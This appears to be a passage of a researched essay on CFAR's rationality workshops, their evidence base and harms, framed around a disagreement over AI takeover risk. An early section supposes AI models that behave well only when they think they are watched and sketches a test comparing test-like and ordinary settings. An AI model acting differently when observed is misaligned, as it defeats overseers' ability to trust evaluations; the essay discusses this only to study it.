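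Consulting the inner simulator helps people examine their intuitions and notice beliefs that they hold only in words. It can also help people who feel that they have no right to an opinion, because everyone has expectations, whatever their credentials. It does not supply missing experience. Sabien writes that it works well in familiar situations and badly with large numbers. He gives the example of someone who has never driven on ice and, when the car skids, feels an urge to slam on the brakes, which is the wrong response. Nobody has lived alongside machines cleverer than people, so Ruth's calm and Samir's dread may be as unreliable as that urge.

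### Finding a claim that matters to both sides

Ruth thinks there is a 1 to 2 per cent chance that AI systems will permanently take control away from people by 2100. Samir thinks the chance is nearly 20 per cent. They try *double crux*, in which two people look for a claim that would change both their minds if settled. Sabien gives five steps for doing this.

1. *Find a disagreement.* A difference in probabilities is enough, so Ruth and Samir qualify.
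2. *Make it specific.* They agree on what "take control" means and set the date.
3. *Look for a double crux.* Each lists what would change their own mind, and they compare lists. Ruth would worry if models turned out to have scruples only while people were watching. Samir would worry much less if their scruples didn't depend on that.
4. *Check it.* Each imagines learning the answer and asks whether their view of the risk would really change.
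5. *Repeat* with the disagreement that remains.

Their double crux is the claim that advanced language models behave equally well whether or not they think somebody is watching. The table gives invented numbers for each person's beliefs.

| | Ruth | Samir |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is true | 90% | 30% |
| Risk if it is true | 0.5% | 2% |
| Risk if it is false | 10% | 25% |
| Risk as things stand | 1.45% | 18.1% |

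For Ruth, the weighted average in the last row is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 per cent.

To test the claim, researchers could give a model the same tasks in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use, then compare how often it breaks its instructions. If they found that the claim was true, Samir's estimate would fall from 18 to 2 per cent, leaving him nearly as doubtful about the risk as Ruth. If they found that it was false, Ruth's estimate would rise from about 1.5 to 10 per cent. A single test might not settle the claim, because a capable model could recognise that the ordinary-looking setting was also a test.

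If the claim is false, Ruth and Samir still differ by 15 points and need another round. They might find that Ruth expects people to notice the bad behaviour and correct it, while Samir expects companies to keep selling the models. Their discussion, which began with a remark about offspring, would then have reached the fourth step of the argument for AI risk, whether people will fail to correct a dangerous system.

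Real disagreements are rarely this tidy, and even the best crux in the adversarial collaboration would have closed very little of the gap. Sabien counts it as a success if two people agree on the if–then statements, even if they never agree on the conclusion.

Double crux addresses deference, since each person has to give their own reasons, and it discourages people from defending a position just because they have announced it. But people may name the first respectable reason that occurs to them, even if their view doesn't depend on it. Ruth might say her view depends on how models behave when nobody is watching, see her claim refuted, and be no more worried than before. Sabien acknowledges that people may discover reasons they hadn't stated. Imagining the answer in advance, as in the fourth step, could reveal such reasons earlier, but only if Ruth is honest with herself about how she would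 react.

Sabien also advises people to assume good faith unless they have clear and specific evidence against it. He compares this to guessing the colour of marbles drawn from a bag in which 70 per cent are black. Always guessing black is right 70 per cent of the time, whereas guessing black at random seven times in ten is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>2</sup>). This rule reduces the number of wrong guesses but doesn't account for how much harm each one does. If Samir worked for an AI company or an organisation that raises money to reduce AI risk, Ruth could believe he was sincere and still check his claims against other sources.

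### Preparing for an unwelcome answer

Ruth may have reasoned well so far and still not want to know the answer. *Leaving a line of retreat* means planning for the unwelcome answer before judging whether it is true. The person states the answer they would hate, imagines it is correct, and works out what they would do in the following week and year. Sabien has people do something similar at the start of goal factoring, when they "prepare to accept all worlds". One of his sample prompts is to spend five minutes imagining that an unpleasant situation will never improve and asking whether one could live with it.

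The answer Ruth doesn't want is that the risk is 10 per cent and that her children face it too. She decides that if that were true, she would keep her job, read about AI one evening a month, write to her political representatives, and go on taking the children swimming. She could live like that, so she no longer needs the evidence to be reassuring.

For Samir, the unwelcome answer is that the risk is tiny. He gave up medicine to work on AI safety, and most of his friends are in the field. If he came to believe this answer, he would have to tell them he had changed his mind, and he might return to medicine a decade behind his classmates. He should plan for this before he looks at the test results, for the same reason as Ruth.

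This exercise addresses avoidance and motivated reasoning, whichever answer a person fears, but it gives no evidence about which answer is true. A person can also write a sensible plan without ever accepting that they might need it.

*Goal factoring* is another way to address the same barriers, in which people work out what a habit does for them. CFAR teaches it with ordinary problems. Valentine Smith was teaching while helping to found CFAR, and he resented the hours he spent marking students' work. He listed six goals that marking achieved, such as giving students feedback and showing that he cared. He then thought of other ways to reach them, including silly ones such as random grades. Eventually he had students mark their own tests in a different pen while he projected the solutions, which met all six goals in much less time.

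Ruth can apply the five steps to her habit of making a quick remark and changing the subject.

1. *Choose an action.* She chooses the remark about offspring.
2. *Prepare to accept all worlds.* She might decide to go on making such remarks, or she might stop.
3. *List the goals.* The remark ends an awkward conversation, keeps her calm, and saves her from taking a position outside her field.
4. *Think of replacements.* She could say, "I don't know, and I don't have time to find out."
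5. *Check.* She imagines saying this at the next lunch and asks whether any of her goals would go unmet.

Sabien recommends a *button test* to check the list in the third step before thinking of replacements. Ruth imagines a button that would give her everything on her list without the remark, and notices whether she hesitates to press it. If she does, she has probably left something out, perhaps that she likes to seem unimpressed by fashionable worries.

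Her new answer still lets her eat lunch in peace, but it doesn't commit her to a claim about AI. Samir could apply the exercise to his habit of bringing up extinction at lunch. The habit may win him admiration and a sense of purpose, which he could find in other ways. Goal factoring can weaken the connection between a belief and its rewards, but it can't show whether the belief is correct. It also requires people to admit motives they may be hiding from themselves.

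### Deciding whether to spend more time on it

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, used to ask colleagues what the most important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. CFAR adapted this into *Hamming questions* about one's own life. AnnaSalamon recommends answering them with pen, paper and a timer. Sabien's prompts include asking which problems one never thinks about because they seem too big, and saying aloud that everything in one's life is fine and noticing what feels untrue. He suggests repeating the exercise a few times a year.

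Ruth sets a timer for ten minutes. She might write down AI, but as a biologist she might well choose antibiotic resistance, where she has a better chance of making a difference. Either answer could be reasonable. The exercise addresses inattention, which may partly explain why so many people tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity but so few name it as an important problem.

One of Sabien's prompts asks which changes could increase a person's positive impact on the world a hundredfold or a thousandfold. This steers people towards problems with enormous stakes, even when the evidence is weak. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, more than most people could hope to prevent in a career. Anyone who compares problems by size alone will always choose to work on extinction risk. Ruth should also ask how good the evidence for her probability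 is and how much her own work would change it. Sabien warns against working relentlessly on whatever seems most important. He tells how the physicist Richard Feynman lost interest in physics when he felt obliged to do great work, and regained it by studying the wobble of a plate that someone had thrown in the air.

A Hamming question doesn't remove social pressure either. A guest among people who worry about AI can easily guess which answer would impress them.

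### Exercises by Arnold and Carlsmith

Raymond Arnold of the forum LessWrong has people plan the entire solution to a puzzle game level before making any move. They then try the plan and quickly find out whether it works. Players tend to conclude that some assumption must be true because the level would otherwise be impossible. They are often wrong, because they have searched for other solutions much less thoroughly than they think.

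The reasoning can be sound. Suppose a player thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain wall can move, which would make the level solvable, and only a 10 per cent chance that the level has a solution if the wall can't move. Since every level has a solution, the probability that the wall can move rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91 per cent. But if she has searched badly and the true chance of another solution is 60 per cent, the probability rises to only 62.5 per cent.

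AI risk may not have a solution. If a plan for safe AI works only if rival companies cooperate, that doesn't make them more likely to cooperate. If the chance was 50 per cent, it is still 50 per cent. Someone who dismisses the risk makes the same mistake if they assume, because the alternative would be hopeless, that people will always be able to switch AI off. Arnold's exercise addresses overconfidence in a first plan. It can't show how large the risk is, and plans for AI seldom fail as quickly and clearly as a move in a game.

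In an essay on what he calls fake and real thinking, Carlsmith says he noticed that his thoughts about AI sometimes lost touch with their subject. He contrasts thinking about one's concepts with thinking about the world, and empty concepts with ones that seem to refer to something. He also contrasts repeating old thoughts with having new ones, defending a position with trying to find out what is true, and dry thinking with thinking felt in the gut. He finds that these five differences tend to go together.

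While writing his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith felt that words such as "intelligence" and "capability" had become abstract. He walked up to a viewpoint over San Francisco at night and reminded himself that something about human beings had built the city. He also found it easier to imagine chimpanzees or pigs genetically altered to have bigger brains than to imagine AI. Such images give people something concrete to think about, but they may bring in features that AI doesn't have, such as having evolved to compete for food.

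One of Carlsmith's exercises is to imagine being wrong in both directions. He imagines insisting that AI systems will be able to do alignment research, and then his friends at Anthropic struggling and asking why he said it would work. He also imagines insisting that it will fail while the same friends make excellent progress. Ruth could imagine telling her students not to worry, and then AI systems taking control in 2060. She could also imagine leaving her laboratory to campaign against AI, and learning in 2060 that AI had stayed harmless while a resistant infection she might have helped cure had killed thousands.

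Carlsmith's exercises address rote opinions, and this one also counters the wish to win an argument. But a thought can feel real without being true. Carlsmith illustrates the shock of contact with reality by quoting C. S. Lewis's description of meeting the living God. A reader who thinks there is no God must conclude that a false belief can produce the same shock, so someone who suddenly feels that AI is dangerous still has to check the argument. Carlsmith claims only that real thinking is better for getting at the truth, and he admits that it takes more effort and isn't always worth it.

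### Programmes from 2016 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, recommended a grant of $111,757 for CFAR to teach reasoning to AI researchers. CFAR planned a workshop for 45 of the most promising AI students, including undergraduates and postdoctoral researchers, at about $2,500 each (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*). It also planned to stay in touch with them afterwards so that they would keep thinking about alignment. CFAR argued in its proposal that even very intelligent people have biases that are especially likely to distort their judgement of AI alignment. The institute also recommended $88,050 for a summer rationality programme proposed by Jacob Steinhardt, whose essays later came first in Gates and Burns's study.

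In September 2016, CFAR used money from the institute to run a workshop called "CFAR for ML" (machine learning). Participants took most of the standard classes, then spent an extra day discussing AI alignment. CFAR treated it as a one-off experiment.

AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) mixed the two subjects more thoroughly. CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran these workshops together about nine times a year from February 2018 until early 2020. Each had about 15 participants, fewer than the 23 at a standard workshop, to leave more time for individual conversations. At that rate, roughly 270 people would have attended in two years.

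MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four-day workshops in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California. Classes on reasoning alternated with sessions on forecasting, possible technical problems in AI and possible lines of research, and there was time for walks, games and long conversations. The workshops were free, and the organisers paid for travel from anywhere in the world. They looked for people whose style of thinking seemed suited to the problem, such as functional programmers, who write software in a style close to mathematics. MIRI also recruited from the workshops, so the organisers had an interest in what participants concluded. The workshops stopped before the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2023 MIRI had no active plans for more.

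CFAR remained somewhat active during its years of hibernation. *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall* invited people to experimental workshops nearly three years after the previous one. In June 2025, CFAR instructors taught a small programme at a summer camp, which Kingsley (2025) describes in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop*. The programme began as an idea for one person to teach a few classes. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* then announced two full-length pilot workshops, in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

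About two-thirds of CFAR's new workshops consist of classic classes, including the inner simulator, according to *What's going on at CFAR?*. Most of the rest teaches people not to impose techniques on themselves the way a distant government might impose a plan on a village. In an activity called Questing, participants take turns of about ten minutes working on a problem they choose, while a partner helps as directed. CFAR also replaced its full-time instructors with part-time ones, partly so that instructors would find it easier to admit that a programme should change or close. *Upcoming CFAR workshop September 30th to October 4th SF Bay* advertised the same mix of old and new classes for autumn 2026.

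Other groups teach similar techniques more cheaply. *Blackpool Applied Rationality Unconference 2025* offered four days in England for £120, including food and a bed, to people who wanted to work on their biggest personal challenges. Small local groups also meet to try exercises from CFAR's handbook. *Past Events*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists workshops in San Diego in December 2025 and London in March 2026 where researchers debated AI safety. FAR.AI advertises these as discussions of the subject, while the announcements from CFAR and Blackpool emphasise general techniques. A computer scientist who wanted both in 2026, as AIRCS had combined them, would probably have had to attend two separate events.

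## Whether the training improves reasoning

Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* reports CFAR's fullest data on its workshops, from a survey that participants answered about a week before they attended and again about a year later. Keys was CFAR's research associate, so CFAR was evaluating itself. Between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 people answered the first survey and attended a four-day workshop, and 135 of them also answered the second. Their average age was 27.

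### What participants reported a year later

Psychologists had already developed some of the measures, and CFAR wrote the others. Keys gives each change as an effect size, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the answers before the workshop. An effect of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. Positive numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

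| Established measure | Change | CFAR's own question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.24* | Effective approaches to projects | 0.45* |
| Happiness | 0.19* | Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41* |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36* |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17* | How often one finds a useful technique | 0.34* |
| Confidence in solving problems | 0.16* | Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31* |
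| Emotional stability | 0.13* | Motivation while working | 0.24* |
| Extraversion | 0.12* | Efficiency while working | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.09 | Satisfaction with love life | 0.15* |
| Belief that one can change | 0.07 | Satisfaction with friendships | 0.11 |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | Social support | 0.11 |
| Less perfectionism | −0.07 | Income | 0.05 |
| | | Useful conversations | 0.02 |
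| | | Hours worked | −0.10 |

Thirteen of the 24 changes were significant, and chance would produce about one, so participants did answer differently a year later. But the five largest changes were all on CFAR's own questions. Those questions may have been better at detecting what the workshop changed, or participants may have learned which answers CFAR approved of. The question about projects, for example, asked whether people think about obstacles in advance, which the workshop taught them to do. For this reason, Keys gives less weight to that result and to the one about emotions, which are the two largest in the table.

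Most of these measures have little to do with judging arguments. Keys writes that the study didn't focus on how accurately people form beliefs, and it included only four direct tests of reasoning. Half of the participants took each test before the workshop and the other half took it afterwards, so nobody saw the same question twice. Three tests covered misjudged confidence, *anchoring* (being swayed by a number one has just seen) and the effect of a question's format. Participants showed no significant bias on any of these three before the workshop, so the tests had little chance of detecting an improvement.

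The fourth test was a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who isn't married. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. People are tempted to answer that nobody can tell, since the puzzle leaves out whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34 per cent got this right, and afterwards 43 per cent did. With only about 60 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Keys would have needed roughly 450 in each to detect a difference of that size reliably.

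### What a control group would add

A year after the workshop, participants were more satisfied with their love lives, apparently because the share in a relationship had risen from 58 to 67 per cent. Those who had a partner were no more satisfied than before. Many people in their twenties find a partner within a year whether or not they attend a workshop, so only a comparison with similar people who did not attend could show whether the workshop helped.

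Keys tried to make up for the missing control group in two ways. He cited other research finding that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at the participants' age, far less than the 0.24 rise in the survey. He also compared people who answered the second survey after different intervals, which ranged from six to eighteen months. If participants had been improving steadily for other reasons, those who waited longer should have changed more, but they didn't. These are good checks for steady improvement, but they can't rule out a single burst of change, as when someone decides to reorganise their life and books a workshop as part of the plan.

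People may also sign up when life is going unusually badly, and most bad periods end on their own. Keys asked five colleagues whether participants tend to arrive at a low or a high point, on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high). Their answers ranged from −4 to 3 and averaged 0.4. The poll is weak evidence because they disagreed even about the direction.

The 61 people who did not answer the second survey are a smaller problem. If none of them had changed, the rise in conscientiousness would be 0.17 instead of 0.24. For the last two workshops, CFAR followed up with people until 88 per cent had replied, and the average change on a combined measure was the same as in the full sample.

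Even a control group wouldn't show whether participants had just learned to give better-sounding answers, because the control group wouldn't have learned what CFAR recommends. CFAR therefore began surveying two friends of each participant as well. *Current Evidence*, an evaluation of the summer rationality programme ESPR, calls Keys's study about as rigorous as possible without a randomised trial, but finds it only partly sufficient.

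### A small trial, and how large one would have to be

CFAR had already run a randomised trial, in the summer of 2012. It admitted 15 applicants at random and used 17 others as controls. A year later, income, happiness and exercise had not visibly improved. Keys reports significant gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems, but he warns that a small study with many questions tends to produce false positives and exaggerated effects. CFAR also interviewed applicants about intellectual topics before the workshops and rated how well they reasoned. Of everything CFAR tried, these interviews came closest to measuring the skill that matters for AI risk. But the ratings were unreliable, and CFAR didn't repeat the interviews after the workshops.

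For the later study, Keys decided against a control group because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them from attending for a year. A waiting list might have been easier. CFAR could have drawn lots to decide who attended first and who attended six months later, then tested everyone just before the second group attended.

Suppose that such a trial compares 22 people from one workshop with 22 on the waiting list, using a good test of reasoning. The standard error of the difference between their averages, in standard deviations, is

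√(1/22 + 1/22) = 0.30.

The observed difference must exceed 0.59 (1.96 times the standard error of 0.30) to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test. A true effect of exactly 0.59 would pass this threshold only half the time. For an 80 per cent chance, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, which brings it to about 0.85. That is nearly twice the largest change in CFAR's survey.

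The number of people needed in each group is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> ÷ *d*<sup>2</sup>, where *d* is the true effect. An effect of 0.3 requires about 175 people in each group, and an effect of 0.16, like the rise in problem-solving confidence, requires more than 600. A trial with 22 in each group would detect a true effect of 0.3 only about one time in six, so a null result would be almost uninformative. When the trial did detect the effect, its estimate would be at least about twice the true size, because an estimate below 0.59 would not be significant.

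A single workshop therefore cannot show whether the training has a modest effect. CFAR could have reached 175 participants by pooling seven workshops of 25 people, and it ran about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020. It might have needed more than 175 participants, because people at the same workshop share instructors and influence one another. If the workshop people attended accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in results, 175 participants in groups of 25 would provide about as much information as 80 independent people.

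### Games, videos and a racing team

The best controlled evidence comes from shorter and narrower training. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared an hour-long computer game with a half-hour video in two experiments funded by a US intelligence research agency. The first experiment covered *confirmation bias* (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the tendency to think oneself less biased than others, and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better. The second covered anchoring, assuming that other people think as one does, and judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. Both the game and the video explained the biases and how to counter them, but only the game included practice and feedback on how biased players' own decisions had been.

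Participants took tests before the training, immediately afterwards, and 8 or 12 weeks later. City, University of London's *video games improve decision making* gives the average reductions in bias.

| | Immediately | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 25% | 19% |

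Some of this improvement could come from practice, since everyone took three rounds of tests. But practice should have helped both groups about equally, so it doesn't explain the game's advantage over the video, which was still 15 percentage points after the delay in the first experiment and 5 in the second. The training also reduced bias on types of problem it hadn't taught. But participants were still taking a test, and may have been more alert to bias than usual.

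Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that warning. They offered the game from the first experiment to business students at HEC Paris. Players look for a missing neighbour and learn, among other things, how to test an explanation. For example, if a cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour turns out well, players learn to check whether the honey was responsible by baking the cake again with sugar instead and changing nothing else.

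In an ordinary class, the same students had to decide as head of a racing team whether to enter a race or withdraw. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Withdrawing had a guaranteed cost, and racing would pay off unless the engine failed. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, with no clear pattern. Another showed the temperatures at races without failures. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The students didn't know that the case was connected to the game.

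Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had. Most trained students still made the wrong decision. The abstract says that trained students were 29 per cent less likely to race, but a fall from 72.2 to 58.8 per cent is a reduction of only about 19 per cent.

Students chose their own training sessions, so the study wasn't randomised, and better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. Trained students scored slightly higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind, although the game could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked at the 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the case, and who were probably more alike. In this group, 48 per cent of trained students and 73 per cent of untrained ones chose to race, which makes early sign-ups a less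 likely explanation for the difference.

The training also made students less confident in their decisions, whichever option they chose, whereas the audience at Soares's Harvard talk became more confident. Becoming less confident isn't always an improvement, but it is a reasonable response to learning how easily one can misread evidence.

It is unclear how long the benefit lasted. Of 57 students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2 per cent chose to race. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between this group and the recently trained students. But the group was so small that the 9-point difference between it and the untrained students could also be chance.

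Few other studies have addressed these questions. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) screened 52 studies of training against bias. Only 12 had adequately tested whether the benefit lasted at least two weeks, and only one had tested whether it carried over to different tasks and contexts. Nearly all of the 12 used games or videos, so they provide little evidence about a four-day workshop.

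### From known answers to AI risk

A racing team can find out within hours that it should have withdrawn from a race. According to Morewedge and colleagues, whether people can become expert in a subject seems to depend on how clear the feedback is, how often the outcome occurs, and how many factors determine it. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well because they constantly make the same kind of forecast and soon see the result, but they are overconfident about general knowledge. Extinction caused by AI can happen at most once, has many possible causes, and gives no feedback beforehand.

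The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64 if it stays dry. After a hundred such forecasts, she can check whether it rained on about 80 of those days.

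By the end of the adversarial collaboration described above, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. If a catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score these forecasts. If none happens, the concerned participant will score 0.04 and the sceptic about 0.000001, where lower is better. Even if the true risk were 20 per cent, the sceptic would get the better score four times out of five.

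Training can still improve someone's judgement of smaller questions that bear on the risk, such as whether next year's models will break rules when they think nobody is watching. It is doubtful that people then use what they learned when they judge the risk as a whole. Physicians, like untrained patients, reverse their preferences between equivalent treatments when a description gives the death rate instead of the survival rate. Philosophers trained in logic show the same reversals on moral dilemmas as other academics. In Coleman and colleagues' experiment, most participants learned to calculate expected value, but the lesson didn't change the priority they gave to extinction. Courses in statistics and postgraduate training in psychology or medicine do seem to help people reason about everyday problems, but they take far longer than a workshop.

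Researchers could test whether the training improves reasoning about AI risk without knowing how large the risk is. They could randomly assign people to a workshop or a waiting list, then give everyone the test suggested earlier, which uses strong and weak arguments. If it does, people who attended the workshop should respond more to the difference in quality between the arguments than people on the waiting list.

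### Salamon's own explanation

Salamon came to think that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with problems such as AI risk. Her explanation in *Comment reply*, which she describes as personal guesswork, is that staff kept or dropped a class according to whether they found it convincing, whether students liked it, and whether it changed students in ways the staff approved of. She thinks they paid too little attention to whether it helped anyone solve a problem in the outside world.

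She had hoped that participants' own goals would provide that test. But many people wanted to do well in a career or at public speaking, where impressing others can feel like progress. Mathematics and programming are stricter tests, because a proof or a program can fail however persuasive its author is. She had also hoped that caring about AI would keep the training focused on what worked, but it took far too long to find out whether a technique helped with AI safety. By contrast, CFAR could quickly see whether a technique moved people towards careers in the field.

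Salamon had believed that people struggled to take AI risk seriously because of gaps in their general reasoning. If that were true, a participant's new worry about AI would be a sign that the training had worked. But someone who had given in to social pressure would look the same, so the belief made it hard for CFAR to notice when it was persuading people without improving their reasoning.

Her main example is *internal double crux*, in which people question themselves about a claim until what they say matches what they actually expect. She based it partly on how mathematicians read a proof, going back and forth until they can see why the theorem must be true. She led many people through a 90-minute version about AI risk, and featured it prominently at AIRCS largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously. She now suspects that it often helped people talk themselves into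 things they already wanted to believe. One man who had burnt out while working on AI safety used it to overcome his worry about returning, and burnt out again about a year later.

A former participant disagreed in the comments and asked whether Salamon's example was typical. They remembered the technique as explicitly leaving both answers open, and said it had taught them to listen to expectations they hadn't put into words. Researchers could test whether the technique leads to good reasoning or self-persuasion by having people apply it to questions with known answers, after paying half of them to argue for the wrong answer. Good reasoning should still bring the paid half closer to the truth, while self-persuasion would move them towards the wrong answer.

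Other commenters defended CFAR's record. One thought that it had made quite a lot of progress, and that AI safety provides even less feedback than teaching rationality. Another reported a permanently stronger sense of control over their own life. Salamon still considers the inner simulator, goal factoring and double crux helpful. She also thinks that workshops often left people more alert and reflective for at least four days, and to a lesser extent for several months. These firsthand reports have the same weakness as the survey.

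The commenter who thought CFAR had made a lot of progress also warned that correcting one bias can make decisions worse if that bias was offsetting another. Suppose a project would take ten weeks of work and its benefits are worth sixteen. Someone who underestimates the time by half, and values future benefits at half their worth, compares five weeks with eight and rightly goes ahead. If a course teaches her only to estimate the time correctly, she compares ten weeks with eight and gives up a good project. A course could therefore raise scores on a test of one bias and still leave people worse off.

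Someone else doubted that people need training to understand AI risk. This commenter had accepted the argument after reading a short story about postage stamps, and had met clever people who couldn't fault it but still didn't take it seriously. That is some evidence that people can reach the conclusion without CFAR's methods, but being convinced by a short story is no better a sign of careful reasoning than dismissing the risk over lunch.

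Several people wanted CFAR to measure its results differently. One suggested recording whether participants could run ten kilometres or had raised their incomes, which would be easy to check but weak evidence of how they reason. Another had hoped for "rationality trials", challenges that are hard to game and resemble some real problems. A third replied that such tests are difficult to design, and knew of no sustained attempt by CFAR to develop one.

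CFAR still relies heavily on instructors' and participants' impressions. Salamon acknowledges in *What's going on at CFAR?* that randomised trials haven't verified most of CFAR's material. Questing scored highest in the survey for the November 2025 workshop. The survey recorded how much participants liked each activity, one of the measures that Salamon thinks misled CFAR before.

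## Reports of harm and conflicts of interest

After twelve years of conversations, Salamon guessed that coming to take AI risk seriously is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. People lost habits and values that they would have good reason to keep even if the risk were real, which she calls *disorientation*. The table summarizes her examples.

| What people lost | A typical thought |
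|---|---|
| Rest and small pleasures | Should I ever buy hot cocoa, now that there is something important to do with the money? |
| Time with friends | Why do they keep making noises that have nothing to do with what will happen to everyone? |
| Ordinary morality | With stakes this large, surely results matter more than honesty? |
| Hobbies and curiosity | Why study history for fun when decision theory is worth vastly more? |
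| Interest in a job, a course or a partner's life | How did I ever find meaning in this job? |
| A sense of what is worth wanting | If happiness is what counts, should I hope for a universe filled with one endlessly repeated pleasure? |
| Trust in their own judgement | Shouldn't somebody at an AI-safety organisation decide my career? |

Someone who gets up in the morning and cares about her friends because God wants her to may doubt the point of both when she stops believing. Atheists do these things too, so there are other reasons, but she has to find them. Similarly, someone who learned to be honest as part of a comfortable life may decide that an emergency excuses lying. Salamon thinks many of the reasons for honesty become stronger when the stakes are high. For example, people trying to control a dangerous technology together need to be able to believe one another.

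Zvi Mowshowitz, who commented on her essay, thought the experience was more like finding a religion than losing one, because a person who suddenly believes that one cause outweighs everything else will naturally give up cocoa for it. Pace answered that losing faith in civilisation's ability to keep people safe does feel like losing a religion. Someone who has lost her reasons for ordinary life needs help finding new ones, but if she has instead found one overwhelming reason, she needs limits on how much she gives up for it.

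### Defences that keep out good and bad ideas

Salamon suspects that CFAR's training added to the problem by weakening defences such as the absurdity heuristic, which keep out false ideas as well as the argument about AI.

For example, participants arrived with a distaste for certain people, organisations or ideas, learned to question the feeling, and became readier to ignore it. They also learned not to justify actions by their social role. CFAR's goal factoring class used to teach people to name the result they wanted instead of saying "I'm studying because I'm a student". This can expose pointless work, but a doctor who thinks this way may also start to treat her duties to patients as negotiable.

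Wanting several things at once is another defence. A participant might say that she likes dancing even though she knows it isn't rational. CFAR warned against dismissing such pleasures, but it also encouraged people to make their goals more consistent, and this sometimes let them recast almost everything they wanted as a means to one supreme goal. If she values dancing only because it makes her a better AI researcher, she will drop it as soon as she doubts that it does.

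Suppose someone hears 100 strange claims, of which 5 are true, and rejects 90 per cent of them whether they are true or not. On average, she accepts 0.5 true claims and 9.5 false ones. If training weakens this defence so that she rejects only 50 per cent, she accepts 2.5 true claims and 47.5 false ones, which is two more true claims and 38 more false ones. Training that helped her recognise half of the true claims, while she still rejected 90 per cent of the false ones, would add the same two true claims without the 38 extra errors.

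One commenter objected that people can't switch off a defence only where it blocks accurate beliefs. Everyone thinks their own beliefs are accurate, so the exception would cover everything, like a rule that the police need no warrant if the suspect is guilty. Another, Eli Tyre, recommended saying "I don't know" first and then offering guesses, marked as such. This seems a good compromise, because it lets people explore a strange idea without committing to act on it.

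### Reality-masking puzzles

Weakening defences is more worrying because instructors might not easily see when it goes wrong. Salamon's idea of *reality-masking puzzles* suggests why. By a puzzle she means anything that gets a person to try things and adjust to the results. A child whittling a stick learns about wood because she sees what her mistakes do to it. In a reality-masking puzzle, a person instead gets better at hiding something from herself.

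Salamon's main example is her habit as a mathematics tutor, described above, of cueing students to look as if they understood. Unlike ordinary rationalisation, which happens in one mind, this habit also involved the students learning to respond to her cues, so a tutor who honestly examined her own reasoning could still miss the fault.

Pace had also tutored mathematics, but without this effect. He wasn't paid, his mother had told him to do it, and he had little reason to care about results. If such incentives are the cause, the danger is greatest for instructors who need their students to reach a certain conclusion. A tutor can guard against this bias by having someone else set and mark a test, but that isn't possible for questions about extinction, because nobody can mark the answers.

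The idea doesn't always tell an instructor what to do. A person's explicit reasoning may lead to a bizarre conclusion while revulsion stops her from following it. Training that quiets the revulsion gives her reasoning more influence, but it also hides whatever the revulsion was responding to. Salamon admits that such cases confuse her.

### Who gets hurt

Kaj Sotala recognised most of Salamon's list in himself, but doubted that weakened defences were the whole cause. He had believed that he had no right to rest, and he traced this belief to existing feelings of guilt and worthlessness. It had also troubled him in a situation unrelated to AI, when depressed, suicidal friends clung to him for help. Rejecting extreme demands to do the most good was part of his recovery, but the problems eased more fully once he addressed the underlying feelings. He also suspects that rationality training attracts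 people with such feelings because it promises control.

Researchers could test this by asking people about guilt and self-worth before a workshop. If Sotala is right, the answers should identify most of those who later suffer. If weakened defences are enough to cause harm, people with no such history should suffer too, and more often after training than after only reading about AI risk.

Pace had several of the difficulties himself. For about six months at university, he began each meeting with a friend by listing 10 to 15 topics and working out which would be most useful to discuss, and many friends found his company taxing. He calls these problems transitional, as they eased when he came to trust his own thinking, and he considers the overall effect on his happiness and friendships strongly positive. However, people who recover and stay in the community are the most likely to comment on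 its forum, so his experience may not be typical.

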